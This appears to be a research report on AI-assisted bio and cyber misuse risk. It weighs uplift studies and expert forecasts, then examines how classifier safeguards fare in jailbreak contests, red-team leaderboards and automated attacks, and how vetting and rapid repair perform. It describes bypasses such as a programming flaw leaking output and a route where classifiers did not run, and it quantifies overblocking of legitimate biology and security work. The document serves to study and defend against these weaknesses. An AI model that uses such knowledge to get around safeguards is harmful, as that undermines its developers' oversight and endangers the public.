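The most direct evidence is the laboratory trial mentioned in the first section, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to a test of unrestricted help than of ordinary use. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety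 training but no laboratory instruction, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

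Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it got that far. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

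The required safeguards depend heavily on the true value within that interval. As a rough illustration, suppose the same ratio applied to a whole attempt in the worked example, which allows at most 0.01 added successes a year.

| Effect of the model on success | Added successes per year | Required risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | None | None |
| 1.42 times | 0.42 | 42 |
| 2.62 times | 1.62 | 162 |
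| 10 times (the original assumption) | 9 | 900 |

A developer could not use the trial to rule out large effects of AI on a complete project. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but they saw too few successes to compare. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to do more, and AI might help with that extra work more or less than it helped in the trial.

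The participants may also have got less from the models than other people would. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

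Models help novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice might gain more. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

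As with the planning study in the first section, good results on computer tests may not carry over to the laboratory. A developer that estimated p₁ from those tests alone would probably overstate how much the model helps a novice complete a biological project. The laboratory trial is better evidence about that project, but it tested models from mid-2025, so a developer releasing a newer model would need to repeat it.

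### Asking experts for the whole risk

Researchers can ask experts to estimate the overall risk instead of calculating it from its parts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then revised their estimates under various assumptions about AI.

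The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median forecast was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It then fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and protected them against jailbreaks, and if suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

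By these medians, the measures would cut the increase from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, a risk reduction factor of 9.5. This is far below the factors of hundreds or thousands in the worked example. Under the British rule for industrial accidents, extended to 100,000 deaths, an added 0.1% chance a year would still be 10,000 times too high. The forecasts also do not show how much of the reduction comes from safeguards on the models, because the 0.4% figure assumes DNA screening as well.

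Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reaches a similar range with a more detailed calculation. He multiplies estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how likely an attack is to become an epidemic. He considers a future AI that helps with planning and enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. He estimates that, without further safeguards, this AI would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%.

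The 90% range around the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, a more than 80-fold difference. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were responding to Righetti's analysis, which drew on an earlier forecasting survey.

### How much weight can expert forecasts bear?

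Such epidemics are too rare for anyone to check a forecast of 0.3% or 1.5% against how often they happen. But researchers can test the same kinds of experts on related questions whose answers can be checked.

In the 2025 study, most participants underestimated how well AI would do on tests. They thought it would not match the top virology team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

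Another panel made the opposite mistake when it predicted the result of the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before they knew the outcome for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with AI as well, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in many fields, were closest, at 8% and 16%, but even they expected AI to double the success rate.

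The trial result did not change the panel's view of the overall risk much. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey, the median forecast for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 people did not change their forecast. The panel may have been right to react cautiously to a small trial of older models. But before the trial, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Forecasts moved closer together in the second survey, partly because participants had seen one another's answers, so the narrower range does not show that the forecasts had become more accurate.

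The panel's forecasts for hypothetical trials are more useful for the uplift model. The median forecast of an outbreak was 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people with AI completed the tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. The forecast was 0.3% if the trial again found no large benefit. A fivefold gain in laboratory success therefore corresponded to roughly a twofold increase in forecast risk. A developer that assumed risk rises in proportion to laboratory success would estimate a much larger increase.

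### Estimates for cyberattacks

Attacks on computer systems are common, so analysts can base their starting estimates on real incidents. *Toward Quantitative Modeling*, a 2025 study of nine kinds of cyberattack, does this and then uses experts' estimates of how the figures would change if attackers had unrestricted access to AI of a given ability. Murray and colleagues explain that the experts link scores on standard AI tests to each input of the risk model, so a new AI model's scores produce a new risk estimate.

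The process takes a lot of expert time. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, each specialist gave 50 best guesses, each with a range. They then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, which they created by giving a language model a different professional background in each prompt.

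In the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as high. An error that large would change the required reduction factor by the same proportion.

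The study found that AI reduced risk in two of the nine scenarios. The researchers think this is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which removed some of the most damaging outcomes from the average. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* therefore advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

The nine models assume unrestricted access, so they estimate the added risk before safeguards. To estimate the risk that remains afterwards, a developer would have to measure how much the safeguards hinder an attacker. The time-based method of Clymer and colleagues is a poor fit for this when an attack needs only a few answers. The cyber estimates are easier to check than the biological ones. Companies suffer ransomware attacks every year, so researchers could eventually use incident records to see whether the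 human or the simulated experts were closer.

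## How well do current safeguards hold, and what do they cost legitimate users?

Red teams have attacked the leading models for thousands of hours since 2025. Their results show roughly how long the best safeguards last against skilled people, which varies enormously with the model and the kind of harm. There is much less evidence about novices, whose evasion time matters most in the calculation by Clymer and colleagues.

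### Two contests against Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Over an estimated 4,720 hours, participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions.

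The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a commercial product. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a programming error that let up to 128 word fragments through after the classifier flagged a reply. The most successful participants mostly exploited the scoring by collecting answers that earned points but weren't very useful.

Anthropic then opened another version to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. After answering seven questions, they each needed at least three more hours for the last one.

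On average, the passing answers earned about 69% as many points as an unrestricted model's answers. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so an attacker who kept working might have earned more. But participants also had an automated grader, which a novice at home does not have, to tell them when an answer was good enough. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of its feedback.

These results can support very different estimates of risk. In the worked example with attackers who spend 200, 500 or 1,000 hours, a 50-hour barrier lowers the added successes from 9 to 7.75 a year, a reduction factor of 1.16. If only four attackers in every 339 could ever find a jailbreak, and those four needed 50 hours, the added successes would instead fall to about 0.09 a year, a factor of about 98. The actual reduction depends on how many of the other 335 would have succeeded with more time, and on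 whether the four would have shared their method.

Sharma and colleagues also connect the results to harm. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they suppose that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. For a ten-step project, the chance of getting one at every step would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They present this only as an illustration. The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but contest participants answered the easiest question in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four.

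### What the pre-release percentages measure

Before releasing a model with these safeguards in May 2025, Anthropic ran automated tests on the classifiers it planned to use. The results ranged from 64.6% to 100%.

| Test material | Share blocked | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions on subjects close to weapons of mass destruction | 64.6% | Scope |
| Virology Capabilities Test, on laboratory problems | 72.3% | Scope |
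| Questions from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% | Scope, on the requests that worry it most |
| 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% | Resistance to known attacks |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bounty program | 98.3% | Resistance to attacks that people devised against an older system |

The two lowest figures come from public question sets that exclude the most hazardous material by design. Anthropic did not expect to block everything in them, so the figures do not mean that a third of dangerous requests got through. A higher score on these sets could even mean that the classifiers were blocking more legitimate biology.

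The figures of 99.7% and 98.3% measure how well the classifiers handled existing attacks. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of the bounty attacks, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood Sharma and colleagues' contest. That is good evidence of improvement, but none of those attackers could try the new system and adjust to its responses. A developer who used 99.7% as the effectiveness in the risk formula would be assuming that nobody will invent a new attack.

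Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer's contribution. On a sample of prompts from their contest, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without refusal training and 14% against one with it. An input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. Refusal training therefore did little to stop people who were trying to get past it, although it may do more against people who simply ask.

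### How newer classifiers compare

Cunningham and colleagues tested four generations of the system against eight target questions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
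|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, costlier one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Detector inside the model first, then an outside classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. The cost of running the safeguard also fell greatly, so a developer can afford to use it on every request.

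The gain in robustness is less certain. If the first and last systems were equally weak, the last one would still have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

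The last design does reduce one common-cause weakness, because its first stage monitors the protected model's internal activity while its second monitors the text. The two stages' scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and together they stopped more attacks than two text classifiers combined.

Successful attacks also differed in how much they damaged the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested a model on science questions under two kinds of attack that had worked on the first system. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. An attacker who found the less damaging method would keep about two-thirds of the model's accuracy, so developers cannot rely on jailbreaks to ruin the answers.

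### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The specialists defeated the older model's biological safeguards in ten minutes with a method that was already public. Defeating the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method. The specialists found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, and the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards.

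A model's safeguards can be strong on one subject and weak on another. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harms. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He credited improvements to companies' investment in safeguards and found little sign that greater capability alone makes models harder to break.

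Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". The time needed depends on who is attacking, and a team that has spent two years breaking models will work faster than most criminals. UK AISI expects novices to take far longer than its experts, but it has not measured how much longer. At seven hours, a single expert could still find a jailbreak and publish it for everyone else within a day.

Experts were still breaking safeguards in 2026. In February, UK AISI announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from May, reports that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the time for biological safeguards in the earlier comparison, but the tests differ too much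 in subject and goal to show whether safeguards had improved.

### Fable 5 and the public leaderboards

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the strongest published record so far. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before release, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic was objecting to an order that had forced it to suspend the model, so it had a reason to present the results favorably. But it also said that perfect resistance is probably impossible at present and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

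An outside test in July supports part of Anthropic's account. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) explains that FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. FAR.AI built the attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques and counted one as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

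The nonprofit also estimated that an attacker would have to spend about $58 to find one for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the figure above $14,000 for the other two models. The attacks came from published techniques, so a good result shows that a model resists known methods, but a new method might cost an expert much less.

The same model does worse under a less demanding definition of failure. Franco (2026) used one AI model to attack others automatically, with goals from every category of harm. His strongest search got harmful output from Fable 5 on up to 6.1% of the goals and from Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5%. The attacking model drew 702 harmful replies from Fable 5, cheaply and without a human expert. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, since a model can give hundreds of harmful replies to different attacks without any one attack working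 across a whole field.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that tests AI models, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026 the results were:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon's. Real attempts vary a great deal in their chance of success. In Gray Swan's figures for public red teaming, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 people (26%) ever succeeded, although some of the others may have tried only briefly.

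A success rate also doesn't measure what the attacker gains. The report that led to Fable 5's suspension came from Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic therefore distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get the model to comply with requests that are probably harmless, from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones.

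In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes scores from zero to three for the ability gained, the range of tasks unlocked, the ease of use and the ease of discovery. The ability gained counts most. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero for ability gained, so a jailbreak's score can fall because other tools have improved. The scale can help developers decide what to fix first, but it can't be used to track total risk over time.

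These tests also measure only some of the safeguards. GovAI's August 2026 survey covers five practices: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. Red teams mostly measure whether further training and real-time monitoring withstand clever prompts. They provide little evidence on whether a determined person could get special access under false pretences.

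### What a clean test proves

Suppose a safeguard fails on a share *p* of attempts, and testers make *n* independent attempts. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

*p ≈ 3/n*

Testers who have seen no failures in *n* attempts can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attacks on Fable 5, so at that confidence level the rate could still be as high as one in every 500 attacks of the same kind. If the search cost $14,200, testers can be 95% confident only that finding a universal jailbreak this way costs more than about $4,700 on average.

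The rule also applies to hours of testing. If the thousands of hours spent on Fable 5 totaled 3,000, the testers could rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of similar work. After release, 1,000 equally skilled people could do 1,000 hours of that work in one hour.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how little assurance a failure-free record gives about future reliability. If engineers start with no useful knowledge of a system's failure rate and it runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is t/(t + s). The system therefore has only an even chance of lasting another *t* hours. To be 99% sure of one more year without failure, engineers would need 99 years of failure-free operation. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that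 other evidence, such as good development practice, could add some confidence but not enough to establish the extreme reliability then demanded of some critical software. AI developers have a harder problem, because each new model or retrained classifier starts a new record.

Both calculations assume that the test resembles later use and that attempts are independent. But Anthropic's 10,000 test examples came from only 25 questions, so the test is much less informative than 10,000 unrelated attacks would be. If the classifiers mishandle one question, hundreds of examples may fail together.

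Attackers also don't sample at random. In FAR.AI's tests on Grok 4.5, 1,000 random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 expert-guided ones produced 385, about 12 times as many per attack. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, experts did about 26 times as well as random search.

Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a filter every time. A test of 10,000 random phrasings has a 99% chance of missing it, and a tester who missed it would report a failure rate below 0.03%. An attacker who finds that phrasing by studying the filter's responses succeeds on every request. The tester's figure is correct for random phrasings but is almost no use for predicting how often this attacker will succeed.

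Clean tests are still useful. If skilled people with strong incentives fail for 1,700 hours, a casual attacker is unlikely to succeed in an afternoon. The tests also allow sound comparisons when testers attack two systems in the same way, as FAR.AI did. But no published test comes close to showing that safeguards reduce risk by a factor of 900 against people who adapt.

### Blocking when almost everyone is legitimate

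A stricter classifier misses fewer attacks but blocks more legitimate requests. Because attackers are rare, even a classifier that wrongly blocks only a small share of legitimate users makes far more mistaken blocks than correct ones.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, ten of them harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones. The table uses three rates that Anthropic's researchers measured on ordinary traffic. For simplicity, it treats all three as rates of mistaken blocks.

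| System | Legitimate conversations blocked | Per day | For each harmful one blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest prototype | 44% | 440,000 | About 44,000 |
| Improved classifiers, 2025 | 0.38% | 3,800 | About 380 |
| Newest system, tested December 2025 | 0.05% | 500 | About 50 |

Even the newest system would be wrong about 98% of the time when it blocked something. If only one conversation in a million were harmful, it would block about 500 legitimate ones for each harmful one. This may be acceptable when a block only denies someone an answer, but developers need more evidence than the classifier's flag before they ban or report a user.

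Repeated flags provide some of that evidence. A person who has 100 conversations a month, each with a 0.05% chance of a mistaken flag, has about a 5% chance of getting at least one. Three or more would be very rare if the flags were independent. But a virologist who asks about viruses every day would keep being flagged for the same innocent reason, so her flags would not be independent.

An average can hide this burden almost completely. If one conversation in 1,000 is professional biology and the classifier blocks 40% of those, the blocked conversations add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. The developer could report that it refuses 0.05% of traffic while the model is of little use to biologists. Anthropic's tests suggest that errors concentrate like this. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in mistaken refusals on chemistry questions. On one set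 of difficult biology questions, Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 17.9%, which rose to 21.5% after it retrained the classifier on reported attacks.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Developers accept some of these mistakes deliberately. Let *q* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the expected damage from answering a harmful request, and *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking does less harm than answering when:

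*q > C / (C + H)*

If a mistaken block costs a user $1 and answering a harmful request causes $10,000 of damage on average, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests blocked near that threshold will be legitimate. As a model becomes more dangerous, the average damage from answering a harmful request rises, so the threshold falls and more ordinary work is blocked.

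Anthropic calls these probably harmless but blocked requests a "safety margin". It says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the wrongly blocked requests to frustrate users. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier only gets answers to requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic interprets the Amazon report as a case of this. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

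SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic blocked many actions used in routine professional security testing until it had better ways to limit them to trusted users. Attackers keep working in the meantime, so a safety margin that slows defenders also harms security.

The restrictions on biology were broader still. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and argues that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while Anthropic improved the classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model handles it, so the user usually still gets an answer. This lowers *C* in the formula. If a weaker answer costs the user 20 cents instead of $1, the line falls from 0.01% to 0.002%, which justifies an even wider margin.

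In August an updated classifier reduced these biology fallbacks by about 85%. Students, doctors, and patients asking about laboratory results benefited most. Anthropic still blocked work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and it acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on dangerous content but published no before-and-after detection rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the old safety margin was needlessly wide or the company accepted more risk to narrow it.

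Public-health workers can lose access when they need it most, as researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reportedly did with Claude during a hantavirus outbreak. In a case like this, *C* may be measured in lives, and a classifier that receives only the text of a request can't account for that. Digital Trends also reports that OpenAI's leaders have hesitated to block biology questions on a large scale because people in public health and drug discovery depend on the answers.

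That reluctance also has drawbacks. According to the same source, hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in 2025. Experts who later examined some of the conversations judged parts of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved.

A wide margin may also weaken the safeguard it is meant to strengthen. In 2025 Anthropic expected few people to search for jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers, partly because the classifiers affected few legitimate uses. When a classifier blocks ordinary biology and security work, many honest people have a reason to look for a way around it. If they publish one, attackers can use it too.

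### Vetted access

Developers can relieve much of this pressure by vetting users. Suppose one virology request in 1,000 comes from somebody who intends harm. This 0.1% chance is ten times the 0.01% threshold in the example above, so the developer should block all such requests. If a vetting process turns away 99% of the harmful users and approves 90% of the legitimate ones, only about one approved request in 90,000 is harmful. That is below the threshold, so the developer can answer approved users even though their questions are the same as before.

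Since 2025, Anthropic has exempted some customers from its real-time weapons classifiers after staff manually check that the organization is legitimate, follows company policies and protects its information. It later introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals more permissive safeguards for biology, according to a notice accompanying its August announcement. In cybersecurity, it offers selected partners Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

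Vetting works best for people with a recognized employer and time to apply. An independent security researcher, a student or a small laboratory in a poor country may have a good reason for asking but little paperwork to prove it. Public-health agencies have the paperwork, but they may not have time to apply during an outbreak, so they need approval beforehand.

The approved accounts also become the most valuable ones to steal. If a developer approves 10,000 accounts and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of falling into the wrong hands, about ten will do so each year. In the worked example, ten unrestricted attempts a year would exceed the limit ninefold. To stay within it, the developer could let through only about one attempt a year.

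Anthropic considers this route unlikely because it sets security requirements for exempt customers, monitors their use and watches for leaked credentials. Those controls work better against theft than against dishonest applicants. People who can pass a check of their qualifications are often trained scientists or security experts, who would also be best able to use unrestricted help. The scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 cases had real research careers, yet the company could not be certain what they intended.

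A developer can limit the damage from a stolen account by giving each customer only the exemption it needs. If a vaccine laboratory's account is exempt only for questions about one family of viruses, a thief gains much less from it than from an account with no classifiers. But the laboratory then has to request another exemption whenever its research moves to something new.

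## Can quick detection and repair make up for failures?

A developer that can't prevent every jailbreak can still limit how long each one works. The protection then depends on how often somebody finds a new jailbreak, how long people can use it before the developer repairs the weakness, and whether an attacker needs help for longer than that. Engineers make the same calculation for equipment that breaks down. If a safeguard holds for *T* days on average and then stays open for *D* days until the developer repairs it, the share of time in which attackers have a working jailbreak is:

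*D / (T + D)*

A safeguard that holds for 27 days and then takes three days to repair is broken 10% of the time. A developer can lower that share by making jailbreaks harder to find or by fixing them faster. Halving the repair time has exactly the same effect as doubling the time the safeguard holds.

In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that effective public universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less".

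### What the forecast means for a 60-day project

Suppose a project needs a model's help over 60 days. If jailbreaks were available as often as the forecast allows, and the days when they worked were spread evenly, the attacker would have 6 to 12 days of access. Clymer and colleagues' experts judged that a novice benefits from no more than three answers a day, so the attacker would get at most 18 to 36 useful answers. Anthropic expected an amateur to need dozens of queries, so even this access might provide a good part of the help.

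Attackers can also use an open day to ask everything they expect to need for the next few weeks, then work from the saved answers. They mainly lose quick help with unexpected problems. If one day in ten is open, at regular intervals, an attacker whose experiment fails the day after a repair has to wait at most nine days for the next open day, which hardly matters in a project that takes months.

The fraction of time that a safeguard is open is an attacker's chance of getting in on a randomly chosen day, but attackers can wait for a jailbreak to appear. Suppose that 12 jailbreaks appear at random times in a year and each works for three days, so the safeguard is open about 10% of the time. An attacker who waits 30 days has a 63% chance of seeing a new jailbreak appear, and one who waits 90 days has a 95% chance. A developer that used 10% as the chance of getting in for the attacker who waits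 90 days would underestimate it by a factor of more than nine.

The length of each opening matters too. Twelve three-day openings and one 36-day opening give the same average, but the long one would cover more than half of a 60-day project without interruption. A developer should therefore report its longest opening as well as the average.

### Did the forecast hold?

By February 2026, the public record was better than the forecast. In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since it launched the new classifiers in May 2025. The firms it pays to watch criminal forums had not found one in private spaces either. Anthropic said it could not tell whether none existed or the firms had failed to get into the right spaces.

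Repairs went less well. Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix jailbreaks that bounty participants and outside testers had reported privately, and it was still working on the most recent one when it wrote the report. It did not say how long the repairs took, so outsiders can't calculate *D*.

Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. In 2025 it described this monitoring as a possible way to measure how often people discover jailbreaks. Without it, the company relies more on reports from bounty participants, testers and hired searchers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concludes from the company's August report that UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If one outside team can find weaknesses that the other channels miss, attackers may be able to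 find them too.

A safeguard can also be out of service without a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it would regard a failure of its output classifiers as somewhat similar to, but worse than, a period with a public universal jailbreak. It said then, and again in February 2026, that it expected such failures to be rare. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

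These people were contractors, not members of the public, and the forecast concerned public jailbreaks, so the episode doesn't directly contradict it. But the safeguard was not in effect on this access route for eleven months straight, including the month when Anthropic repeated that such failures should be rare. Fast repair can't help until someone notices the failure. thezvi concludes that a person who claims to have got past the classifiers may well have found a route where they weren't running.

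A good record can also go out of date quickly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that UK AISI's automated attack came only a month after Anthropic's newest classifiers did so well in testing. An estimate of *T* based on those tests would have been too optimistic within weeks.

### How fast can a developer repair a classifier?

The idea of relying on repair goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). Attackers had publicly broken some of the best static defences within hours of their release, so the paper tested how well a developer could defend a model by learning from each successful attack.

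In their method, a language model takes one observed jailbreak and writes many variations of it for other harmful requests. The developer trains a filter on these variations together with harmless requests. In tests on six families of attack against three models, the best filter needed a single example from each family to cut the success rate of further attacks in the same families more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of modified attacks, which it had not seen, more than 15-fold, while refusals of harmless requests barely rose. The average success rate over both kinds of attack was 12% with a filter trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% with one trained on up to 1,000 variations per family.

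Peng and colleagues chose the modified attacks in advance, while a real attacker would keep adjusting to the new filter. Every modified attack belonged to a family the filter had already been exposed to, so the results don't show how it would handle an entirely new kind of jailbreak. The researchers also assumed that the developer could recognize harmful replies after sending them.

Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from the contest that Sharma and colleagues ran. It trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of the contest and tested it on the second half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic because the later attacks came from people who were still inventing new approaches. But those people were not attacking the retrained classifier, so they could not adapt to it.

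The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and another one to two hours to evaluate. Deploying it could add days. Anthropic expected ordinary repairs to take one to ten days, but said it might need weeks or months to fix a fundamental weakness exposed by an attack. Its choice of repair would depend partly on how good the jailbreak was and how widely it was known. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for making that judgment.

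Training is therefore the shortest part of the process, and noticing a jailbreak may be the longest. If people share one privately for six weeks before the developer hears of it, and the repair takes three days, the jailbreak works for 45 days, and an instant repair would shorten that only to 42.

Each repair can also make the classifier stricter. This retraining raised the false positive rate on difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, as mentioned earlier. Anthropic thought adding harmless advanced biology to the training data could reduce the problem. A developer that repairs its classifier every few weeks would have to add such data each time, or legitimate biologists would lose a little more access with each repair.

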